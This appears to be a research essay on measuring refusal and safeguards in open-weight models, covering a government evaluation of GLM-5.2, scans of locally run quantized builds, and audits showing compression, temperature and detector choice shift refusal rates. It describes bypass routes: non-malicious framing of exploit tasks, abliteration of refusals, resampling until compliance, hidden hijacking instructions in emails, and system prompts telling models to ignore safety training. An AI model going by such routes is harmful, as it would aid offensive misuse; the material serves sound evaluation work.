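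The other test used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which is based on recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and works as an agent to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused to continue or a safeguard blocked it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

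CAISI ran both tests on its own servers with the same weights at the same precision, so changing the task was enough to take GLM-5.2 from refusing most requests to refusing none. An exploit-development task does not declare a criminal purpose, and security researchers do the same work to fix software. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive cyber work when the framing is not overtly malicious.

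SaferAI's cyber tasks came from a benchmark, and as described they sound more like ExploitBench than the 30 openly malicious requests. If so, SaferAI's result agrees with CAISI's. AISI's experience also agrees with CAISI's result, since AISI worked through 70 narrow tasks and several simulated networks "largely unimpeded by safeguards". The results conflict only if readers take "refused none" to cover outright requests for help with sabotage, which SaferAI may not have tested.

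However, ten tasks are too few to rule out a high refusal rate. A model with a 26% chance of refusing each task would still refuse none of the ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). AISI's larger set of tasks makes a rate that high less plausible for GLM-5.2, although "largely unimpeded" does not specify a refusal rate.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models it tested. This implies that GLM-5.2 refused or evaded at least some questions, whereas SaferAI reports no refusals. The questions may explain the difference, if SaferAI's dual-use tasks sounded more like ordinary laboratory work. The scoring may also differ. CAISI counts only answers that a grading model judges "fully compliant", so a vague or partial answer lowers the compliance rate,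 but an evaluator who counts only explicit refusals would not count that answer as a refusal.

Configuration could also have contributed, but some possible differences would have increased refusals. The Next Web notes that Z.ai can put safeguards around its own hosted service. If SaferAI used a public service with such filters, it should have seen more refusals than CAISI, which used none, so filters can't explain a result of zero. A different system prompt or a host running a more heavily compressed build might explain it.

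The measured refusal rate also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model refuses a task 30% of the time, independently on each try. An evaluator who tries once will record a refusal 30% of the time, while one who makes five attempts and counts the task as refused only if the model refuses all five will record a refusal 0.24% of the time. Both could report their result as the model's refusal rate. The second method is more relevant to claims about misuse, because a person who gets a refusal can ask again.

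For cyber tasks, the difference in tasks can explain the whole disagreement, even if configuration had no effect. For biology, the evidence doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from the tasks or the configuration. Running CAISI's 30 malicious requests in SaferAI's setup, and SaferAI's tasks on CAISI's servers, would test this directly and take little effort. If GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in both setups, configuration would explain little of the disagreement.

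None of these results covers someone who alters the weights. CAISI says it did not test a version with the refusals removed, and mentions abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses the internal signal associated with refusing. It calls its safeguards results a lower bound because they measure how easily someone could misuse the model through prompting alone. In the notation used earlier, CAISI searched the part of A(B) that an adversary can reach by prompting. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks is useful information about that part, but someone who can run a model of this size on their own servers can probably also find or make a copy without refusals.

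### What a matching score can establish

CAISI says it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a US mathematics competition. It says it did this to rule out errors in the setup and to verify that quantization had not significantly degraded performance.

The check works well for the first purpose. If CAISI had made a serious mistake, such as the short limits on answer length in Verma's experiment, its scores would not have come close to Z.ai's. Any evaluator who hosts a model can easily run the same check, which would also catch engine faults like those Pape and colleagues found.

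It is weaker evidence about quantization. CAISI does not print Z.ai's scores next to its own or say how close two scores must be to count as a match. Its GPQA-Diamond result was 91.4%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The 95% range therefore runs from about 87% to 95%, which is too wide to reveal a loss of a point or two. Dataconomy gives the model's AIME 2026 score as 99.2, but CAISI's table of results has no figure for that test. AIME is also a poor test for compression damage, because the model has almost completely solved it and Liu and colleagues found such damage mainly on the hardest problems.

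CAISI does not say which precision Z.ai used for its published benchmark scores. If Z.ai used the 16-bit weights, CAISI's match at FP8 is evidence that rounding did little harm. If Z.ai used the FP8 version that it seems to sell, CAISI compared FP8 with FP8, and the match shows only that both set the model up properly.

The check also doesn't cover agent tasks. SWE-Bench Verified might have covered them, but CAISI notes that its own scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', as they were for K2 Thinking, probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Evaluators therefore couldn't conclude anything definite about precision from a mismatch in scores.

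Even so, the check is good enough for CAISI's capability claims, because the matching scores make a serious mistake in this setup unlikely. The conclusion that GLM-5.2 resembles Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks would still hold with an error several times larger.

This argument does not work for refusal, because Z.ai published no safeguards benchmark scores to reproduce. The mathematics result cannot substitute for one, since a build can keep its general quality while losing some of its refusals. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests is therefore a finding about the FP8 version. It may well hold for the 16-bit version too, because the rounding is slight, but the science and mathematics scores do not show this.

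The direct method is to send the same requests to both versions and count the answers that change. Thirty requests are too few for this, even if every change goes from refusal to compliance. If the two versions were equally inclined to refuse, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability that five changes would all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%. With six changes it is 3.1%, so at least six answers must change before the difference passes the usual 5% threshold. Six changes are a refusal shift of 20 percentage points on 30 requests, but only 2 points on 300. An evaluator who wants to say that compression left refusals intact needs hundreds of prompts, and should sample each one more than once, since the same build may refuse on one try and comply on the next.

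CAISI's tests of agent hijacking raise the same issue, but here the potential victim is the person running the agent. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, it appeared to need more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US ones. A company that runs GLM-5.2 at 4 bits can't use a test at FP8 to infer how well its agent resists hijacking, however closely the mathematics scores match.

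### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI had disclosed less about its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published two months earlier, on May 1, 2026. It named the GPU types and said it had used the developer's recommended settings, much as it later did for GLM-5.2. But it did not state the precision, reproduced only one of the developer's scores (on GPQA-Diamond), and reported no safeguard tests.

The missing precision mattered more in this case because CAISI was disagreeing with the developer. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with models about two months old, while CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek could reasonably ask whether CAISI had served the model properly. The GPQA-Diamond match rules out a gross fault, but V4 Pro did well on that test, scoring 90% against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which an agent rewrites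 software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A check based on science questions is weak evidence that the model was served properly for a long agent task of that kind.

CAISI's explanation is that DeepSeek reported the benchmarks on which its model did well, whereas CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. This is probably right, because sixteen points is far more than a model usually loses from careful 8-bit serving, and developers have a reason to choose flattering tests. Still, naming the build would have taken one line and removed one alternative explanation.

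The July assessment adds that CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models' weights and hosted them itself, but it states the precision only for GLM-5.2. Its DeepSeek V4 Pro scores are the May figures to one more decimal place, so it compares GLM-5.2 at FP8 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at an unstated precision. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8%, with standard errors of 4.5 and 5.4 points. The test could not have separated the two models even if CAISI had served them identically.

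## What people run on their own machines

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at FP8 on its own cloud servers, a setup that few private users could copy. Evaluators who want to test what people actually run have to estimate it, because no central log exists. Researchers have done this by scanning the internet for exposed servers and by counting downloads.

### Scans of exposed Ollama servers

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet without a password, and anyone who finds the server can then list its models. The most detailed figures on precision come from *Silent Brothers*, in which SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, reports on a scan it ran with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. Over 293 days, the scan recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

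Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. About half of hosts (48%) had Q4_K_M files. Of the quantizations observed, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, followed closely by 1–3 billion and 4–7 billion. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a typical local deployment is a Llama model of about 8 billion parameters at Q4_K_M.

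However, about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, produced nearly 76% of the observations, averaging roughly 240 each, compared with about 11 for each of the others. The top three model families ranked in the same order whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or days. Similarly, Q4_K_M was the most common format on every type of network, including universities, large clouds and home connections.

A more serious problem is that the scan could not detect most private use, including laptops with Ollama's default settings, phones, and company clusters behind a firewall. Including these machines could shift the figures in either direction, since a cluster has the memory for higher precision and a phone may need more compression. People who expose a server to the internet, often by mistake, may also choose different models from people who don't.

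Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, ran a similar scan every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses. Llama again came first, with 46% of all model listings, and Qwen2 had 21%. But the most common individual model was smollm2:135m, which has 135 million parameters. Its file is 271 megabytes, or about 16 bits per weight, so it is not a 4-bit build. The third most common was nomic-embed-text, which converts text into numbers for search and can't answer or refuse a harmful request.

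The family names are also misleading. The model mistral:latest had 620,840 listings in this data, three times as many as the tenth-largest family, yet no Mistral family is in the top ten. The scan must have counted it under another family, probably Llama, whose design it resembles. The 46% therefore doesn't measure how many people run Meta's models.

Both teams mainly measured what was installed. Xu and colleagues sent no prompts and requested only each server's model list and software version, so a model that someone tried once counts as much as one that is used all day.

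### Downloads and default settings

Download counts cover some of the people whom the scans miss, but they show a much smaller share of quantized models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's own records up to August 2025. Among the most popular models, quantized ones accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024, whereas 4-bit formats had a 72% share in the Ollama scan. Both figures could be right, because Hugging Face also distributes image generators, speech models and search models, and its records do not include downloads from Ollama's own library.

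The typical size is just as uncertain. In the same data for 2025, the average downloaded model had about 20 billion parameters and the median had 406 million. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 models, all language models, and found that those under 10 billion parameters received about 75% of downloads. They warn that automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of people.

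These download counts also don't reliably separate one build from another. Hugging Face has no single label for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". Ollama shows download counts only for whole models. Its pages for *llama3:8b* and *llama3:8b-text-q8_0*, an 8-bit build of a different variant, both show 24.2 million.

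Default settings may be better evidence, since many people presumably never change them. When someone runs a GGUF model from Hugging Face, Ollama picks the Q4_K_M file, or another format if there isn't one, according to Hugging Face's instructions. But the plain llama3:8b build in Ollama's own library is Q4_0, an older 4-bit format, so two people who type almost the same command can get different 4-bit files.

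### Files that do not work

Some available builds are broken. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested all 305 eligible builds from 15 model lines in Ollama's official library, along with 22 popular community files from Hugging Face. To be eligible, a library build had to follow instructions, write code, include its quantization in its name and be no larger than 8 gigabytes.

Each build attempted 15 easy Python tasks. Patodiya marked a build as suspect if it solved at most two of them while high-precision builds of the same model typically solved at least eight. A suspect build counted as non-functional if it also solved fewer than 10% of the 164 tasks in a larger benchmark.

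Seven of the 305 library builds, or 2.3%, were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion parameters, and they made up 14.6% of the 48 builds in that group. No 4-bit build was non-functional. The definition of non-functional excludes models that do badly at every precision, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder, which failed most of the easy tasks even at 16 bits. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of 216 builds from Ollama's library and the publisher Unsloth, gives these results some support. Patodiya reports that it also classed Ollama's 2-bit builds of Phi-3, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B as unusable.

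Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, and every tensor (block of weights) matched, so the files were not corrupted. The library's builder had apparently rounded the weights without calibration (guidance from sample text, as in AWQ and GPTQ). With calibration, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 at three of its four failing levels. The 1.5-billion-parameter version still worked when rounded the same way without calibration, so the rounding method alone isn't enough to predict a failure.

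Broken builds can also distort a safety test. These files did not crash or refuse. One 3-bit build answered a programming question with a fluent introduction, a function name and a description, but no working code. Such a build could appear never to refuse if an evaluator counts only explicit refusals, or perfectly safe if the evaluator counts useful harmful answers.

### Whether to test the commonest builds

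The main argument for testing common builds is that defaults put the same few files on many people's machines. A test of the default build covers all of those people and can reveal faults that a test at the developer's precision would miss. Testing basic function can also be quick. Patodiya's 15 tasks took about 30 seconds per build on one consumer graphics card. Ollama's library nevertheless served five of the broken files unchanged from August to October 2026, with no warning on their pages.

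The set of most-used models seems to change more slowly on people's own machines than on hosted services, so an evaluator could reasonably test the models that stay in use and update the list every few months. Xu and colleagues saw 26,087 local model names, half of them on 18 days or fewer, but llama3:latest and mistral:latest were present on 360 of the 362 days with data. Hosted use has shifted faster. Among the open models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, according to Lambert and Brand. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out that December and had 27.2% by January.

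Popular models are also rarely the ones that raise the gravest concerns. Evaluators can learn little about GLM-5.2 from a hacking test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In its documentation, Ollama recommends gpt-oss:20b and qwen3-coder for local use and offers larger models, such as GLM-4.7, through its cloud service. This is a problem only if "typical" means the most popular model overall. An evaluator of GLM-5.2 can instead test the build of that model that people use most, which for very large models may not be a 4-bit file. In May 2026, Lambert and Brand listed the ten most-downloaded models above 250 billion parameters. The list included the FP8 version of the earlier GLM-5, with 7.9 million downloads. It did not include the 16-bit version, which suggests that version had fewer downloads than the tenth-place model's 3.8 million. This lends some support to CAISI's decision to test GLM-5.2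 at FP8.

The objection about labels is harder to answer. In Patodiya's tests, two files of the same model, both labelled Q3_K_M, solved 0 and 89 of the 164 tasks. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, files labelled as 2-bit and 3-bit used 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight, because the usual blocks did not fit the model's dimensions.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found that even a detailed description may not identify a file. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, and none fully recorded how the quantization software had been compiled. When they tried to recreate the Q4_K_M files in four repositories, using the standard recipe and the information on the repositories' pages, none came out identical. For the three Qwen3.5 models, this was partly because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe does.

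An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by testing specific files and publishing their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. For a given model, the evaluator could test Ollama's default build and the two or three most-downloaded community files. Users could then compare hashes to check whether they have a tested file. Names are not enough, because a publisher can replace a file and keep its name. This happened to one build in Patodiya's sample between the first test and a later check.

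File hashes have limits too. The broken Phi-3.5 file was also on Hugging Face under three other names. Two of the copies were identical, but the third held the same weights in a file with a different hash. Publishing a hash of the weights alone would have identified all three. A different hash may also reflect very little difference between models. Liu and Tsai quantized one small model with two versions of the same software, compiled with different settings, and got different files. The two quantized models had perplexities, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 10.750 and 10.744, a difference within the noise. They did not test whether the two models refused the same requests.

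The evaluator would still have to record the prompt template, the engine and the other settings. In Patodiya's sample, two community builds of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B had no template, so Ollama used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the correct one. System prompts also vary. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts using standard prompts with instructions for the model to ignore its safety training.

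### Data for a weighted average

Tests of a few fixed files support claims about those files. Calculating the usage-weighted average also requires each build's share of use, ideally measured as the number of prompts sent to each file under each template and group of settings. For refusal, the relevant share is that of harmful requests, which may differ from the share of all requests if people with harmful aims prefer particular builds. Neither the scans nor the download counts provide these shares. Hosting companies could publish totals by build, and the makers of Ollama and similar programs could collect some of the data from users who agree to share statistics, though people who misuse models would probably be the least willing to share theirs.

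Partial data still puts limits on the average. If the tested builds account for a share k of all use and refuse m percent of harmful requests on average, weighted by use, the overall refusal rate lies between

k · m and k · m + (1 − k) · 100

If k is 0.6 and m is 95, the overall rate could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, a range too wide to be of much use.

Each build's share of use matters less when the builds behave similarly. If ten popular builds of a model all refuse between 94% and 96% of harmful requests, the average weighted by use also falls in that range, whatever the shares are. An evaluator can therefore test several common builds first to find out whether usage data would change the result.

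## Audits of refusal in compressed builds

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether ordinary compression, with no attacker involved, changes what a model refuses. Their headline results conflict. In one audit, most of the AWQ and GPTQ builds refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals. In another, 4-bit AWQ did no harm to seven of nine models. The audits covered different models and methods, and they defined failure differently.

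### No method is safest for every model

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) covers 66 quantized variants of four models in its current version, and no method was consistently the safest. The main test in an early version, which covered two models, has 1,067 English questions that GPT-4o rated as likely to draw a refusal on ethical grounds and that people then checked. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe, and it agreed with human experts 92% of the time.

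Of three 4-bit methods, QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive parts of the weights unrounded, was the safest for Llama 3.1 8B but the least safe for Mistral 7B. At 16 bits, Llama gave safe answers to 93.1% of the questions and Mistral to 84.8%. QUIK kept Llama at 93.3% but lowered Mistral to 76.4%. AWQ, another of the three, lowered Llama to 89.5% and Mistral to 83.1%.

The number of bits was also a poor guide to which build was safer. The QUIP# method left Llama at 84.4% with 4 bits and 84.3% with 2 bits, while AQLM with 2 bits left it at 89.0%.

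The size of the loss also depended on the questions. On an older and easier set, Llama lost 0.6 points under AWQ instead of 3.6. A multiple-choice test of safety knowledge could not measure refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama with its refusals removed by abliteration, and it scored 73.9% on that test, the same as the original. On the open-ended questions, its share of safe answers was 30 points lower than the original's. The altered model could still identify the responsible answer, and picking it from a list doesn't require refusing anything.

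### Good quality scores with fewer refusals

People who compress a model usually check first that it still writes well, and if it does, they may see no need to retest refusal. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether skipping the retest is safe.

The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters: two Llama 3.2 models, two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. It includes a series of GGUF formats and a 4-bit GPTQ build for each model, and 4-bit AWQ builds for five of them. Kadadekar measured quality with three automatic scores, including BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text. The refusal prompts came from AdvBench, a widely used set of short, openly harmful instructions. The audit compared each build with the 16-bit version of the same model, or with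 the most precise version available.

A build counts as "hidden-danger" if

ΔQ ≥ −2 and ΔR ≤ −10

where ΔQ is the change in quality and ΔR the change in refusal rate, both in percentage points. Someone who looked only at the quality score would probably approve such a build. Nine builds met the rule, and a tenth, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

| Format | Compressed builds | Hidden-danger builds | Largest judge-scored change in refusal, in points |
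|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds met the rule, with losses of about 12 to 68 points. Both Qwen2.5-1.5B builds would also have met it if their quality had not collapsed along with their refusals. But no Q4_K_M build changed by more than 2.73 points when a language model judged the answers. The published percentages fit a set of 220 prompts, in which 2.73 points would be a net change of six prompts. This is good news for people who run Ollama's default builds, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after considering all the safety tests.

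Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all, and worked out for each of six models whether the two rose and fell together across formats. In every pair, the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others. This does not prove that quality and refusal move in opposite directions in some models, because chance would usually produce such a split. If two measures were unrelated, the signs for all six models would agree only 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, of the time. But a quality measure that is unrelated to refusal still can't stand in for a refusal test.

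Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that would be easier to check. The direction in the network associated with refusal was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including the ones that refused much less, so it didn't help. The wording of refusals worked better, because builds that had lost many refusals tended to open their answers in more varied ways instead of with the same stock phrase. A score based on such changes flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed ones. Because the score was tuned on these same builds, it might do worse on new ones.

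### Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ

The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drop in refusal rate in the audit, 68.18 points, or 150 fewer refusals on 220 prompts. Its BERTScore rose by 8.49 points, so it easily passed the quality condition.

Both numbers need correcting. The 68-point figure apparently comes from a search for stock refusal phrases, because the judge model recorded no change larger than 51.36 points for any GPTQ build. At least 17 points of the loss therefore depend on how refusals are identified. The rest of the loss does not seem to be one judge's mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers from across the audit and agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them, and every hidden-danger build kept its classification.

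The rise in quality isn't real either. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which gives the same figures for this build, attributes the gain to degenerate output that scored better on surface measures while becoming more repetitive. The build was therefore damaged, but the damage wasn't visible in its quality scores. This strengthens the case against relying on those scores, but it weakens any claim that the build stayed fully capable while losing its refusals. Like the non-functional builds that Patodiya found in Ollama's library, a build that repeats itself may neither refuse nor help.

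Other 4-bit builds of this model behaved very differently. Its Q4_K_M build was among those that moved by 2.73 points or less. Abbas, Zia and Windridge compressed the same model with NF4, a 4-bit format built into a common software library, and its refusal rate on AdvBench requests changed by 0.4 points. The problem must therefore come from the GPTQ method or from how this particular file was made, not from 4-bit precision itself. The audit doesn't separate those two explanations, but testing a second GPTQ build made with different sample text would help.

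### A more reassuring audit

In the same month, June 2026, Prasad and Pal reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models from six families at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures. This produced about 322,000 answers across 161 configurations, or roughly 2,000 each. A panel of six judge models classified whether each harmful request had succeeded.

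At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The only clear increase was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate nearly doubled from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal describe standard quantization as usually "safety-neutral" and consider it reasonable for strongly aligned models.

Part of the conflict with Kadadekar comes from differences in what the two audits tested and measured. Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits, so their results don't bear on the 4-bit GPTQ builds, which include Kadadekar's worst case. Kadadekar counted lost refusals, whereas Prasad and Pal measured attack success, which requires a harmful answer. If a build responds to a dangerous request with repetitive nonsense, it has lost a refusal, but the attack has still failed. If compression damaged a model badly enough, its refusal rate and attack success rate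 could both fall.

The AWQ results are harder to reconcile, since both audits tested AWQ at 4 bits. Kadadekar found hidden danger in three of five builds, while Prasad and Pal found clear harm in one model out of nine. The choice of models probably explains some of the difference. Kadadekar's AWQ losses were 62 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 23 for Llama 3.2 3B and 16 for Mistral 7B, and the two models not classed as hidden dangers were both from the Qwen family. Different models could have produced a much better or much worse average.

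*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto) reports that quantization consistently worsened safety in tests in English, Korean and Arabic. The seven unharmed models are therefore evidence that 4-bit compression can leave refusal intact, but they don't justify assuming that it will in an untested model.

### Temperature and precision together

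Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. If the model gives token i a score z_i, the probability of choosing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Suppose an answer can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and the refusal's logit is 2 higher. The model then always refuses at temperature 0 but complies 12% of the time at temperature 1.

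Prasad and Pal found that temperature mattered more than precision for vulnerable models. As the temperature rose, the models' decisions became much less stable, with a flip rate of up to 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. The average can obscure this instability because some prompts flip from refusal to compliance while others flip the other way. A test with one answer per prompt would not reveal it either.

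The instability also makes anecdotes unreliable. *Q-resafe* (2025), which audits quantized models and presents a method for repairing them, includes an example in which Llama-2-7B-chat refused a request at temperature 0.9 and complied at 0.7. With random sampling, the same model can give both answers at the same temperature, so this one pair is weak evidence that a lower temperature is more dangerous.

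In Prasad and Pal's measurements, compression and temperature did not systematically compound each other's effect on attack success. If compression alone raised attack success by a points and temperature alone by b, both together would raise it by a + b if they did not interact. Prasad and Pal's index of the departure from this sum ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Most values were negative, meaning that the combined damage was smaller than the sum.

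The formula for temperature shows how this can happen. Suppose that compression moves the lead of refusal over compliance from 0.2 to −0.2. At temperature 0, the model goes from never complying to always complying. At temperature 1, compliance rises only from 45% to 55%, because random sampling already made the model comply often before compression. If a firmer refusal's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.5, the model still never complies at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 compliance rises from 12% to 18%. An evaluator who tests the compressed build only at temperature 0 would miss that rise.

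### How the detector changes the result

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) asked how much of the reported change comes from the tools that count refusals. They ran eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on the 520 AdvBench instructions at 16 bits, 8 bits and 4 bits (NF4).

Let π be a build's true refusal rate. A detector catches a share s of the real refusals, and correctly passes over a share c of the other answers. The rate it reports is then

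m = s · π + (1 − c) · (1 − π)

If the refusal detector's sensitivity s and specificity c are the same for the original and compressed builds, the reported difference in refusal rates equals the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1. For any detector better than chance, this factor is between 0 and 1, so detector errors can make a real change look smaller but can't create a false one. However, compression may change how a model phrases its refusals, and s or c may then differ between the builds. Suppose both builds refuse 80% of requests and the detector never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of the original's refusals but only 75% of the compressed build's, it reports rates of 72% and 60%, a 12-point drop even though the true rates are equal.

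Detectors miss refusals for trivial reasons. Abbas and colleagues started with a common design that looks for any of 30 phrases, such as "I can't", in the first 200 characters of an answer. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the phrase list did not match, and some refusals began after a long preamble. On 90 answers that two people had labelled, the detector found only a third of the refusals. The sample deliberately included many of these hard cases, but even outside them the detector found only 60% of refusals. A corrected version, which handles curly apostrophes and reads the whole answer, found 80%.

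With the corrected detector, four of the eight models refused significantly less at 4 bits:

| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits | Change in non-refusal at 4 bits, in points | Prompts whose outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 4.8% | +4.0 | 4.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 14.4% | +9.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91.5% | −1.0 | 5.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90.6% | +6.2 | 17.7% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.2% | −1.2 | 2.7% |
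| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.3% | +0.4 | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | +0.8 | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63.1% | +18.5 | 28.1% |

Only the increases for the three SmolLM2 models and Gemma are significant. The net change understates how many prompts changed outcome, as the last column shows. For SmolLM2-1.7B, 28.1% of the prompts changed outcome and the net change was 18.5 points, so about 23% went from refusal to non-refusal and about 5% went the other way. At 8 bits, the same model's refusal rate was 10.2 points higher than the original's.

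A measured drop in refusals can overstate the rise in harmful answers. Averaged over the eight models, the corrected detector recorded a loss of 4.7 points of refusal at 4 bits. From the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that about 2.6 of those points were answers that helped with the harmful request, 1.0 were answers that neither refused nor helped, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector had missed. If another audit's detector made similar errors, that audit's headline figure could be nearly twice the rise in harmful answers. But one can't simply halve Kadadekar's losses, since these proportions came from different models and a different rounding method.

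The estimate of 2.6 points has a 95% range of 1.7 to 3.5, but that range assumes that the detector's errors are equally common at both precisions. There are too few human labels to check this assumption, and they are compatible with a difference in error rates large enough to cancel the estimated effect or double it. The two labellers also agreed only moderately about what counts as a refusal. But all the automated tools detected fewer refusals at 4 bits on average, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

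Tools disagreed even more in Kadadekar's data, where the phrase search and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart for the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B. Almost every change that compression caused in these audits was smaller than that. Two evaluators could therefore publish very different refusal rates for the same file, and a reader who compared one tool's figure for the original with the other tool's figure for a compressed copy would mistake the difference between tools for a large effect of compression.

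The choice of prompts affects an audit's findings as much as the choice of refusal detector. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-1B hardly changed on harmful requests, but its refusal rate rose 5.2 percentage points on the safe requests in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. On the same safe requests, the refusal rate rose 22.4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, although neither model had changed significantly on the openly harmful prompts in AdvBench. An audit that used only harmful prompts would have described both Qwen models as unaffected.

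Even the order of the prompts can change individual results at 8 bits. The 8-bit method in this study also rounds the activations, so an answer depends slightly on which other prompts the software processes alongside it. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the AdvBench prompts, 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's 520 labels changed at 8 bits, compared with one at 16 bits. The changes went both ways, so the overall refusal rate barely moved. Anyone counting changed answers between two builds, as the test suggested for GLM-5.2 would require, should therefore run each build twice to see how many answers change at the same precision.

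### Which refusals change

In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) explain changed decisions through margins. A margin is how much the model prefers one option to the other, like the lead of refusal over compliance in the temperature example. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, compression shrinks the original model's margins, and how much they shrink predicts how many decisions flip.

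*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a related formula, derived for models that score which of two answers is better. If rounding adds random noise with a typical size of σ to a margin m, the probability that the decision flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of half a σ, the probability is 31%. At two σ it is 2.3%, and at three σ about 0.1%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred where the margin was less than two σ. Average accuracy could conceal them completely. In one test, 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions while its accuracy moved by 0.07 points.

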